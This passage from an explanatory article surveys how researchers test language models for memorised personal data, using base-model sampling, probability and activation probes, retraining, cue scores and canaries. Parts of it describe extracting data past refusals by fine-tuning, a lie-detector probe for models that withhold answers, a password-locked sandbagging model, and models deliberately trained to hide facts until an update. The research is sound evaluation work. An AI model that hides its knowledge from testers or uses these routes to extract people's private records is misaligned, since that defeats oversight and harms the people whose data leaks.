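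For those people, the risk does seem low. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compared ordinary sentences with prefixes from training text as prompts for three open base models. With ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% with prefixes. With no prompt at all, the models reproduced about as much training text as with prefixes, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Most of that text was licences, code and templates.

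Even at 0.03%, a service that answered a million messages would produce about 300 such copies. Chat models may well have lower rates than these base models, but people don't have to be attackers to see the text. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) includes innocent users and bystanders among the possible viewers of leaked training data.

Someone looking for a particular person's address can reword the request after a refusal, and the SSP-Bench results suggest that the wording can make a large difference.

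The other kinds of access bypass the deployed chatbot. Fine-tuning may produce a copy that refuses less. Anyone with the weights, including anyone who downloads an open model, can run the model without the chat template, the operator's instructions or the output filter.

The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so it includes these routes. A low score on a chat model supports a developer's claim that the model seldom discloses personal data in response to the prompts tested. To claim that the model doesn't hold the data, the developer would need a test that refusals can't affect. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the chat version of GPT-3.5 would be very hard to audit by itself, but that its base model might not have been. OpenAI hadn't released the base model, so outsiders couldn't test it.

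## Testing base models, probabilities and retrained copies

A tester with more access than an ordinary user can often avoid refusals. The least intrusive way is to test the base model from which the developer made the chat model. Someone who has the chat model's weights can also calculate the probability the model assigns to a true record, examine the network's internal calculations, or train a copy further and test that. A positive result from any of these tests is good evidence that the data is in the weights, provided the tester has ruled out guessing, but a negative result is harder to interpret.

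### Testing the base model

Prefix completion and free sampling work as intended on a base model. Pre-training also uses far more text than the later stages, so most of what a chat model has memorised probably comes from pre-training.

Nasr and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs each from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. In the base model's outputs, 4.11% of tokens belonged to memorised passages, and nearly one output in ten contained such a passage. The chat model's outputs contained none. Zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% of outputs, so the chat model produced memorised text at least 30 times less often than the base model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for books in Llama 3.1 405B, although Cooper disputes its metric.

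A base model's score can overstate or understate how much the chat model leaks. Later training may overwrite some memorised text, so the base model may hold records that the chat model has lost. The chat model may also have memorised text that the base model never saw. Barbero and Gu (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models readily reproduce data from the later stages of training. If a developer trains on customers' conversations in those stages, a base-model test will miss any personal data they contain.

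Outsiders often can't run the test because companies that sell access to chat models rarely offer the base versions. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), davinci-002 was the last available model in its OpenAI family without reinforcement learning, which developers use to shape a chat model's replies. Some developers who publish weights also release only the chat version. Without the base model, an auditor has to ask the developer to run the test or provide supervised access.

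Recent base models may sometimes refuse too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' output. Chatbot replies on the web include refusals, so a base model could learn to continue a request for someone's address with a refusal. This affects instruction probes more than prefix completion, where the prompt looks like an ordinary document.

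### Calculating the probability of the true record

A chat model that refuses still assigns some probability to every other reply, including the one that contains the true record. A tester with the weights can calculate that probability without the model producing the record, using the method Hayes and colleagues applied to suffixes.

For a chat model, it helps to split the probability in two:

Pr(record) = Pr(the reply starts as an answer) × Pr(record | the reply has started as an answer)

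Suppose a ten-digit phone number takes five tokens of two digits each. The chat model refuses 99.9% of the time, but once it starts to answer, it gives each token of the true number a probability of 0.9. The probability that it starts to answer is 0.001, and the probability that it then produces the whole number is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Greedy decoding therefore always produces a refusal, while random sampling produces the number about once in 1,700 attempts.

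The second factor shows that the model has almost certainly stored the number. A model with no information about it would give each two-digit token a probability of about 0.01, and all five together about 10⁻¹⁰. The product of the two factors is the risk from a single request. The second factor alone is much closer to a measure of what the weights contain, and it can't be recovered if a tester reports only the product.

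Refusal training can still distort the second factor, because it changes the weights and may make phone numbers less likely even after an answer has begun. Comparing the true number with made-up numbers corrects for part of this. ProPILE made a similar comparison using other people's numbers. If training made every phone number ten times less likely, the ratio between the true number's probability and the others' would stay the same.

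The comparison fails if the developer trained the model against particular records, for example those of people who had complained. Such training lowers the probability of the true number but not of the made-up ones, so a stored number could score the same as one that was absent from the training data. It could even score lower, which would be suspicious because there is no reason for a model to give an unusually low probability to a number it hasn't stored.

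The calculation also depends on the wording before the record, so testers should try several contexts, including the text that preceded it in training and some without the chat template. Testers can't do the calculation if a service returns only text.

### Reading the network's activations

A network calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer between the prompt and the next-token probabilities. Activations can contain information that the output doesn't show. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested this on factual questions by training a simple classifier on three models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked the answers better than any score based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

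Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model can hold information that has no effect on its output. The last layer turns the activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant c to every score V changes nothing, because the constant cancels:

exp(Vᵢ + c) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + c) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

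If a fact changes the activations in a way that the last layer converts into an equal change in every score, that token's probabilities stay the same even though the fact is present inside the network. Under some simplifying assumptions, the team proved that the activations can carry any amount of information about a fact while the output reveals none of it. A low probability therefore can't establish that the data is gone. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in real models.

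The team studied models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information. They trained a small decoder on each layer's activations, using some of the supposedly forgotten answers, and tested it on the rest. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a news story was 2005. Three models, each treated with a different unlearning method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders reading a layer near the end of each network all produced 2005.

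A decoder like this is trained on real answers, so it may also learn to guess. Running the same procedure on a model that never saw the stories would show how much of the decoder's success comes from guessing.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical response to it. The version for language models works as follows:

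1. Take multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing discourages it from doing so.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each option. Subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, and average the differences over all the questions.
3. For a new question, measure how far each option's activations point in that average direction. The option with the highest score is the one that the model appears to recognise.

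Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, with 25% expected by chance. It reached 93% on a model that other researchers had trained to withhold its abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

This method is close to what a privacy tester needs because it separates a model that withholds an answer from one that lacks it. To test for a person's phone number, the method would have to pick the true number from several invented ones. The tester must already have the true number, and the invented ones must be equally plausible. Dingeto used questions on general and hazardous knowledge, so the method's accuracy on personal data is unknown. Dingeto also showed that a developer can train a model to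 defeat the test.

A negative result is ambiguous even without such training. After Dingeto applied an unlearning method called RMU to one model, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The test therefore can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that was never there. This matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether the data is in the model now.

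More importantly, the knowledge may have survived in a form the test can't detect. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that RMU looks successful when tested with simple linear readouts, but that their own decoders could still reconstruct the content. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, when one kind of readout finds nothing, it is safer not to conclude that the knowledge is gone.

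### Retraining a copy

In the most intrusive method, the tester trains a copy of the chat model on other text, which changes its weights, then repeats the test for memorised data. If the copy produces a passage that was absent from the new text and too long to guess, the passage must have been in the original model's weights.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr and colleagues retrained three chat models on 1,000 passages each so that they would continue text instead of conversing. One set of passages was ordinary text from the Pile, and the other was memorised strings they had previously extracted from GPT-3.5. They then sampled 1,000 outputs and counted only matches that weren't in the retraining data. The table gives the share of output tokens in memorised passages.

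| Chat model | Before | After retraining on ordinary text | After retraining on extracted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

These models are now of historical interest, but the results show that refusals and the chat format had been hiding memorised text. GPT-3.5's starting rate is imprecise because it came from only about three outputs, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

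The rates after retraining don't measure how much each model had memorised, because they also depend on the choice of retraining text, which changed them by a factor of four for GPT-3.5 and twelve for Llama. Training on memorised strings probably also makes a model favour text of that kind.

Llama is the only one of the three whose base model was available for comparison. Its most productive retrained copy reached about a third of the base model's 4.11%, and the copy retrained on ordinary text reached 3% of that figure. A retrained copy can miss most of what a base-model test would find. Later training may have removed some of the missing text, or retraining may have failed to bring it out.

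The same study shows how much the results depend on which texts the tester tries. Retrained copies exactly completed over 75% of strings that GPT-3.5 was known to have memorised, of the kind that the chat model had mostly failed to complete. They completed about 4% of excerpts from books and toxic web text that might or might not have been in the training data.

Personal data was rare in the outputs. Three sampled outputs from the retrained copies of GPT-3.5 contained a phone number or email address, as did two from retrained GPT-4. A model that often outputs memorised text doesn't necessarily leak contact details often.

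Combining retraining with adversarial prompts, which people design to get past refusals, can extract more memorised text than retraining alone. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) showed this for Llama 3 chat models in *Retracing the Past*.

### Retraining on other people's records

Retraining can also target personal data directly. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) retrained models on a few real pairs of names and email addresses, then asked for other people's addresses. After retraining on ten pairs from the Enron emails, GPT-3.5 gave 699 of 1,000 addresses correctly.

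Ten examples are enough to reveal the name-based pattern of Enron's own addresses, so that result may partly reflect guessing rather than recall of stored records. The team's tests on GPT-2 show that the pattern makes a large difference. They trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until its recall faded, and finally on 30 real pairs. The largest version recovered over 35% of all the addresses but only 3.71% of those outside Enron.

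Even 3.71% was at least 20 times the rate before retraining, so the retraining did more than reveal Enron's pattern. But many private addresses also contain the owner's name. For GPT-3.5, outsiders can't answer the question, because they have no version of the model that they know wasn't trained on the Enron emails.

Chen and colleagues propose that later training hides old associations without erasing them. In the smallest GPT-2, they compared activations for name–address pairs before and after the Wikipedia training. The activations stayed similar in most layers and changed mainly in the last, and retraining on a few pairs brought the last layer back close to its earlier state. This is suggestive, but the comparison covers many pairs at once, so the similarity could mean that the model still processed names and addresses in a similar way, even if it had lost the link between a particular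 person and their address.

### A model that had seen the records and one that had not

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that was missing from Janus's work on GPT-3.5. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 3,000 name–address pairs made from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until it gave only 42 of 100 target addresses. Next they retrained it on a small set of addresses it had generated, without supplying any true records. They also trained an unexposed control, a second GPT-2 Medium, in the same way but without the 100 targets, and applied exactly the same weight changes to it.

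| Model | Targets recovered before | Targets recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the 100 targets | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

The 13% shows how many addresses a model could work out from the names alone. The control also tests whether the retraining simply taught the first model the answers, since some of the addresses that model generated for its own retraining happened to be correct. If the retraining had done so, the second model should have improved too, but it recovered no more addresses than before.

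In a further test, the team retrained the first model on generated addresses for people who appeared nowhere in the data, and checked that none of the target addresses was among them. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57%.

The control's one weakness is that the weight changes were fitted to the first model and may work less well on the second. A stricter control would also have retrained the second model on addresses it generated itself. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that retraining can expose records a model has seen, rather than teaching it to guess them.

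The conditions favoured recovery. Li and colleagues used six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and ran the unexposed control on only one. Gains ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points. The main dataset was Enron email addresses, and the team derived each person's name from the address, so every name gave a strong hint of the address to be recovered.

The retraining method failed when the names gave no hint of the addresses. The team trained a model on random pairings of names and addresses, and it recalled 95% of the targets. After further training on Wikipedia text, it recalled 1%, and retraining it on generated addresses didn't change that. The Wikipedia training may have erased the pairings, in which case a test of the earlier model would have greatly overstated what the later one held. Or the pairings may still have been in the weights, but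 this kind of retraining couldn't recover them. Phone numbers and diagnoses are more like random pairings than addresses built from names, so a failure to recover them this way would be weak evidence that the model doesn't hold them.

Another experiment suggests that the method can miss a lot. For addresses outside Enron, an earlier version of the method raised recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7%, while retraining on genuine pairs raised it to 80.7%. Some of that larger gain may come from better guessing, but a tester who tried only the earlier version would have concluded that there was almost nothing more to recover.

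Retraining also recovered almost no additional addresses after unlearning. Recovery rose from 71.0% to 71.3% after a mild version of an unlearning method called NPO, and stayed at 32% after a stronger version. This is somewhat encouraging for unlearning, though it covers only one method on one small model, and the mild version had left most of the addresses easy to obtain by asking, even before retraining.

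### Retraining can increase disclosure without increasing recall

A retrained model may disclose more personal data because it has become less careful with information in the prompt. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, retrained several chat models on harmless examples of an office assistant that used any information it could access without asking first. The models became much worse at judging when to share private details from files and earlier conversations, and their accuracy on one benchmark fell by an average of 70% relative to its starting level. When the examples showed an assistant that asked for permission, accuracy fell by less than 1.5%.

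None of this involved recalling training data. To test what a retrained model has memorised, a tester therefore has to keep the target data out of the model's prompts, files and stored conversations. Otherwise, a change in how the model handles its context could be mistaken for recall of a memorised record.

### Whether testing one version can vouch for later ones

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers, even with unlimited questions, can't show how it will behave after an update or fine-tuning. This is because two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same update.

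A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another shows why. Its output equals its input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of the outputs could predict that training will affect the two versions differently. Training changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. If one training step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight from each, the weights in the first version both become 0.99, and the output becomes about 0.98 times the input. In the second version, the 0.1 becomes 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0, so the output is zero for every input.

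The team then built language models with this property by training Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to withhold facts about fictitious authors but reveal them after a single update on unrelated, harmless text. Both models scored 0 on questions about the facts before the update and 1, the maximum, after an update on 32 everyday instructions.

These models show that this behavior is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers deliberately trained them to behave this way, using the same facts that later came out. The same update left the score at 0 in ordinary Llama and raised it only from 0.125 to 0.150 in ordinary Mistral. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises by accident. The retraining experiments on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat show a milder form of fragility in models that nobody had deliberately trained to be fragile, although bringing the text out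 took more than one small update.

A test result therefore applies to the version tested. A developer who offers fine-tuning or publishes weights should also test retrained copies, using more than one kind of retraining text. When Bakman and colleagues retrained their two rigged models on school maths problems, both still scored 0. A tester who used only the maths problems would have passed both models, even though retraining on everyday instructions made them reveal everything.

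## Telling memorised answers from good guesses

A correct answer is evidence that a model has memorised a record only if the model was unlikely to guess it. While refusals make testers miss data that a model holds, correct guesses make it appear to have memorised records it never saw. Guessing is a particular problem with personal data because many records are short or follow rules that a capable model knows, such as company email formats.

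### How much evidence one correct answer gives

Suppose a tester tells a model that Jane Miller works at Northfield and asks for her email address. The model answers jane.miller@northfield.example, which is correct. A model that had never seen the address might well give the same answer, because many companies use that format. Now suppose the tester supplies all of her phone number except the last four digits. If those digits are random, a model that has never seen the number has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing them.

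The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

Pr(correct answer | memorised) / Pr(correct answer | not memorised)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the model had memorised the record by this ratio. The table assumes that the model has memorised 1% of such records and always produces those it has memorised.

| Correct answer | Chance of guessing it | Probability that the model had memorised it |
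|---|---|---|
| Email address in a format that half of companies use | 50% | 2% |
| Last four digits of a phone number, one attempt | 0.01% | 99% |
| Last four digits, 256 different attempts | 2.56% | 28% |

The correct email address is almost no evidence of memorisation, while the correct phone number is nearly conclusive if the model gets one attempt. More attempts extract more memorised records, as the earlier results on repeated queries showed, but they also make a lucky guess more likely. Testing more people has a similar effect. With 100,000 phone numbers and one attempt at each, guessing alone would produce about ten correct answers.

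Real digits are less random than this, since businesses often choose numbers that end in zeros. A diagnosis is even harder to interpret, because a model that names the same common condition for everyone will be right about every patient who has it.

The field's usual minimum of 50 tokens is a rough way to make correct guesses unlikely. The chance of a correct guess depends on how predictable the text is, so twelve random digits can be better evidence of memorisation than a much longer run of ordinary prose.

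### Scoring the cues in a prompt

A cue is anything in the prompt that could let the model guess the target without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only when the prompt contains few cues. The paper calls this cue-resistant memorisation.

Their cue score compares the target s with the prompt p, after removing punctuation and capital letters:

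c(s, p) = (length of the longest unbroken string found in both s and p) / (length of s)

A score of 0 means the prompt and the target have nothing in common, and 1 means the prompt already contains the whole target. For phone numbers, the formula uses only the digits. For email addresses, it scores the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

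Jane Miller's email address has a cue score of 1, because her name and employer supply all of it. If her phone number has 12 digits and the prompt contains the first eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

The tester then picks a threshold τ and calculates the hit rate only for records that score below it:

HR(τ) = (correct answers with c < τ) / (all records with c < τ)

The score measures how much of the target is in the prompt, which isn't quite the same as how easy the rest is to guess. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the phone number above, although a correct answer would be strong evidence of memorisation. The formula also misses cues that share no characters with the target. A prompt that mentions insulin makes a diagnosis of diabetes easy to guess, yet the score would be close to zero.

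### What remains once testers control for cues

Luo and colleagues applied the score to three multilingual base models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. They took names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the models' public training data. In the prefix-completion test, the prompt was the 100 tokens before each address or number. These are the results for the largest model:

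| Target | Correct answers | Hit rate | Average cue score, correct | Average cue score, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Nearly all the correct answers came from prompts that revealed most of the target. For records with a cue score below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language. Half of the correct phone numbers were French, which the team attributed to many near-identical numbers in the French data. They also read through the correct answers and found that many prompts already contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two.

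The results were similar when the prompt gave a person's name, with or without one other detail. The largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of these prompts and almost never the right phone number. Of its 172 correct addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign came almost entirely from the owner's name. The model had produced only three of the 172 in the prefix-completion test. If it had been recalling stored addresses, it should have produced more of them in both tests.

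The best evidence comes from 16,826 records whose email addresses weren't in the training data. At each level of cues, the model's hit rate for these records was almost the same as for the training records, so having seen a record made little difference to whether the model got it right.

A few correct answers are hard to explain as guesses. The largest model completed an English phone number with a cue score of 0.20 and a Swedish one with a score of 0.33. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed a Lithuanian number with a score of 0. Unless these numbers are placeholders or follow some simple pattern, the models had probably memorised them. A privacy tester should look at such cases one by one, because they are too few to raise the average hit rate much above zero.

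Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks of personal data better than memorisation does. That is convincing for the models they tested, but those are older base models, small by current standards, and larger models memorise more from fewer repetitions. The team also used greedy decoding and stopped after 15 tokens, which may have cut some long addresses short. And *Sleeping Secrets* showed, using random name–address pairings, that a model can memorise personal details without cues.

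Even when a prompt contains no cues, a model can produce real data by coincidence. When the team asked the largest model for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone, it produced 2,074 real ones, 0.28% of all the numbers it generated. They consider this negligible. It is hard to say how many of these the model had memorised, because an invented number can belong to someone. If a training set contained 10 million different ten-digit numbers, about one in every thousand random ten-digit numbers would match one of them.

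### Comparing models trained with and without a record

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed to see a record is to train it again without that record. This is the idea behind counterfactual memorisation, a measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023. For a record x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

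The averages cover many training runs on different random selections of the data, because a single run could be unusual.

Suppose models trained on a page with Jane Miller's details give her email address 60% of the time, and models trained without the page give it 55% of the time. The counterfactual memorisation of the address is only 0.05, so the models mostly guess it. If the figures for her phone number are 60% and 0.01%, its counterfactual memorisation is almost 0.6.

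The result depends on what the tester removes. If Jane Miller's phone number appears on a dozen websites, removing one page may change almost nothing, so that page will score close to zero even though the model has memorised the number. To find out whether a model has memorised a person's data, the tester has to remove every copy, including reworded ones.

Cost is the main obstacle to retraining a model without each target. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* describes an experiment that took 50 extra training runs per random seed, each leaving out one of 50 targets. That was feasible because the model had only 124 million parameters. For a large commercial model, even one extra run would be extremely expensive. It is cheaper to train a single control model without a whole group of records, as the *Sleeping Secrets* study did.

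### Filtering out answers that are common everywhere

The prior-aware metric tries to get a similar answer from the finished model, without any retraining. A suffix s may be probable after a prefix p because the model has memorised that they go together. It may also be probable after all sorts of prefixes, as "United States of America" is. The metric therefore sets two conditions:

Pr(s | p) > m

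Pr(s | p) / Pr(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its true prefix. In the main tests, m was 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. The second requires the suffix to be much more probable after that prefix than in general. To estimate the suffix's general probability, Pr(s), the tester prompts the model with 5,000 random passages from its training data and averages the probability of s across them. The researchers set n separately for each model, using suffixes that language models are known to predict easily.

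They applied this to two older families of base models, OPT and Llama, each with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure was for four-token names of people, places and organisations. Many of the names that failed belonged to politicians, celebrities and countries, whereas the names with the highest ratios were obscure. A web search for the top-scoring example found only one page.

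Larger models completed more sequences correctly, but a smaller proportion of those sequences passed the second condition. The extraction rate may therefore rise partly because larger models are better at predicting text.

To check the metric, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorisation in the 50-target experiment. The correlation was 0.71, which is high enough for ranking records, but the metric could still be quite inaccurate for any single record.

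The metric has a serious gap for personal data. Jane Miller's email address is very unlikely to follow a random passage but quite likely to follow her name and employer, so the ratio is very large and the address would count as memorised even if the model had guessed it. The metric filters out suffixes that are common everywhere, but not those that the prompt gives away. The cue score was designed to catch these, so a tester could reasonably use both.

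The metric can also err in the other direction. The researchers tested 1,000 passages whose exact combination of prefix and suffix occurs only once in the training data, and found that about 40% of the extractable ones were common by their definition. They interpret this as generalisation. But a suffix may occur elsewhere in the data after different prefixes, or in slightly altered copies, and the model may have memorised it from those. The metric tests whether a suffix belongs specifically to one prefix, whereas someone whose phone number appears on many pages cares more whether the model has memorised the number at all.

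### Setting a threshold with unseen records

A cue score and a list of common phrases each deal with one source of good guesses. Cooper and colleagues propose a test that covers all of them, because it measures directly how well the model does on comparable records it can't have memorised:

1. Choose the records to test, and collect N similar records that weren't in the training data.
2. Score both groups in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the true suffix.
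3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α and find the threshold. With 999 unseen records and α = 1%, it is the tenth-highest score among them.
4. Count a tested record as memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

If the groups are comparable, an unseen record has at most a 1% chance of passing. This limit applies to each record separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 records could still get about 100 false positives. Certifying a low rate also takes many unseen records, because the lowest rate a tester can certify with N of them is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.02% for 5,000.

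An extreme example shows why comparing training passages with unseen ones works. When the team put passages in the prompt and asked a chat model to repeat them, it reproduced training and unseen passages equally often. A tester who used only training passages might mistake this for extraction. Including unseen passages raises the threshold so high that no passage counts as extracted.

The same thing happened with a more serious method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. It worked for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

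The test shows that short text gives much weaker evidence of memorisation than long text. The team tried it on OLMo 2 32B with the Wikipedia passages described earlier. To keep false positives rare, they required a probability of 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, but only about 0.000009 for a 50-token suffix. With the false-positive rate set at about 0.1% and the expected false positives subtracted, 1.06% of the 10-token suffixes and 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes counted as memorised.

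Those short suffixes were ordinary encyclopedia text, but a phone number of the same length is much harder to guess. Phone numbers should therefore be compared with other people's unseen phone numbers, in similar prompts. If the prompts for the tested email addresses give the owner's name and employer, the prompts for unseen addresses should too. Any cue then helps the model guess both groups equally, even a cue that a formula would miss.

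Finding records the model has not seen can be difficult. To test how much of *The Hunger Games* a model had memorised, the team compared it with a later novel by the same author. That novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen, so they had to remove such quotations. Personal data raises the same problem, since a page published last month may contain a phone number that has been online for a decade. Leaving such records in the comparison set makes the test too strict, so it produces fewer claims of memorisation without adding false ones.

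As with the other tests of outputs, a record that fails may still be in the weights.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A disagreement about books centres on how much these precautions matter. Liu and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then prompted them with summaries of passages from copyrighted books that weren't in the retraining data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken matches of more than 460 words.

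The percentage comes from a coverage score. The team generated 100 outputs for each passage and marked every word of the book in a match of at least five words with any output. They then unmarked any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, and discarded any remaining match shorter than five words. The score is the share of the book's words still marked.

Cooper, whose account of memorisation and extraction was used in the first section, makes three main objections. The first is that five matching words are too few to rule out coincidence, especially with 100 outputs per passage. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the coverage score was between 20% and 51%, although no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its target passage.

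Cooper also argues that the summaries leak text. They give the model the names, events and distinctive words of a passage in their original order, and a good writer could use these to produce several short matches with it without having read the book. Removing five-word overlaps with the prompt doesn't prevent this. Liu and colleagues themselves found that the average summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its passage.

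The study didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books could only come from coincidence or from the summaries, so it would show how much to subtract from the coverage measured for the other books.

To control for coincidence, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% in the main experiments after retraining on the same author's other books and 48.5% after retraining on a different author. Chance matches could therefore account for between a fifth and a third of the average score. But the outputs in this comparison came from summaries of other books, so the control can't detect text that leaks from a book's own summary.

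As another control, they retrained the models on synthetic stories, which produced much less extraction. Cooper replies that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment, and that the control changes only the retraining text, so it doesn't test a book the model has never seen.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence about the longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the overlap between a summary and its passage had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the part summarised in the prompt, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied their wording.

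Cooper accepts that a match of, say, 200 words couldn't come from rearranging a summary. So the two sides agree on the main point, that these models have memorised long passages of some books. The coverage figures are much less certain. The headline figure of 85–90% is probably too high, but the published controls can't show by how much.

### Whether a correct guess does less harm

If a chatbot gives Jane Miller's home address to her stalker, she is in the same danger whether the model memorised the address or guessed it. This is a good objection to any privacy evaluation that discards correct guesses altogether. A tester who wants to know what users can find out should count every correct answer.

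Guesses often add less danger than memorised answers. Anyone who knows Jane Miller's name and employer can try the obvious email address without a language model, and in the Enron tests a simple rule guessed addresses better than GPT-Neo. A model that guesses will also be wrong about many other people, so the user has less reason to trust any one answer. The prior-aware paper similarly argues that statistically common details leave people some plausible deniability. This argument is weaker when the user can check the answer, for example by visiting a street address.

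The difference matters much more when someone has to decide what to do about a correct answer. If the model memorised Jane Miller's email address, retraining it without her records should stop it from producing the address. If the model guessed the address, neither retraining without her records nor unlearning them will prevent that, so the developer would have to make the model decline such requests or filter its output.

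The distinction also affects how a regulator or customer should judge a developer. A developer that had carefully removed personal data before training could get the same score as one that hadn't, if both their models were equally good at guessing email addresses.

A tester can measure both how much personal information a model reveals and how much of that is due to training on the records by reporting its number of correct answers next to the number from a comparable model that never saw them. Suppose the first model gives the right email address for 30 people out of 100, and the second gives it for 28. Anyone using the first model can obtain 30 correct addresses, but training on those people's records accounts for only about two of them.

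## Planted secrets and membership tests

When a privacy test finds nothing, the tester usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Developers can avoid this problem by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data. Because they know every canary and how many copies they planted, they know what a test should find.

### Canaries and the exposure score

The standard method comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The developer takes a fixed phrase such as "the random number is", completes it with random digits, and adds it to the training data a chosen number of times. After training, the tester calculates the probability that the model gives to the phrase with each possible number, and sorts the numbers from most to least probable. The planted number's position in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

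log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

A six-digit number has a million possible values, which gives these scores:

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying numbers in the order the model ranks them. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, its rank is random, so about half score below 1 and only one in a thousand scores 10 or more. The 999,999 numbers the developer didn't plant serve as unseen records for comparison, and they are certain to be comparable because the developer drew the planted number at random from the same million.

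Exposure can be measured even when the model refuses to answer, because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly, as in the scoring of real records described earlier. Refusal training that makes all the numbers equally less likely doesn't change their order.

For the same reason, high exposure doesn't mean the model will output the secret. Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in the training data of a small model, and it ranked first among a billion candidates. But the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the phrase alone would not have produced the number.

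Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. A canary planted once had negligible exposure, and one planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10. The model was tiny by current standards, so the result is of historical interest, but the method is still used.

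### Why canaries may be easier or harder to memorise than real records

Canary tests show only how a training process handles the planted canaries, so a developer has to judge how far the result applies to real people's records. A canary made of random digits in a stock phrase looks unlike the surrounding text. *The Secret Sharer* recommends unusual canaries like this for approximating the worst case, and more ordinary ones for the average case.

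Canaries can also be harder to memorise than real records. Developers typically plant exact copies of one sentence, but details can be easier to retrieve when the wording varies, as they sometimes were in *Hubble*.

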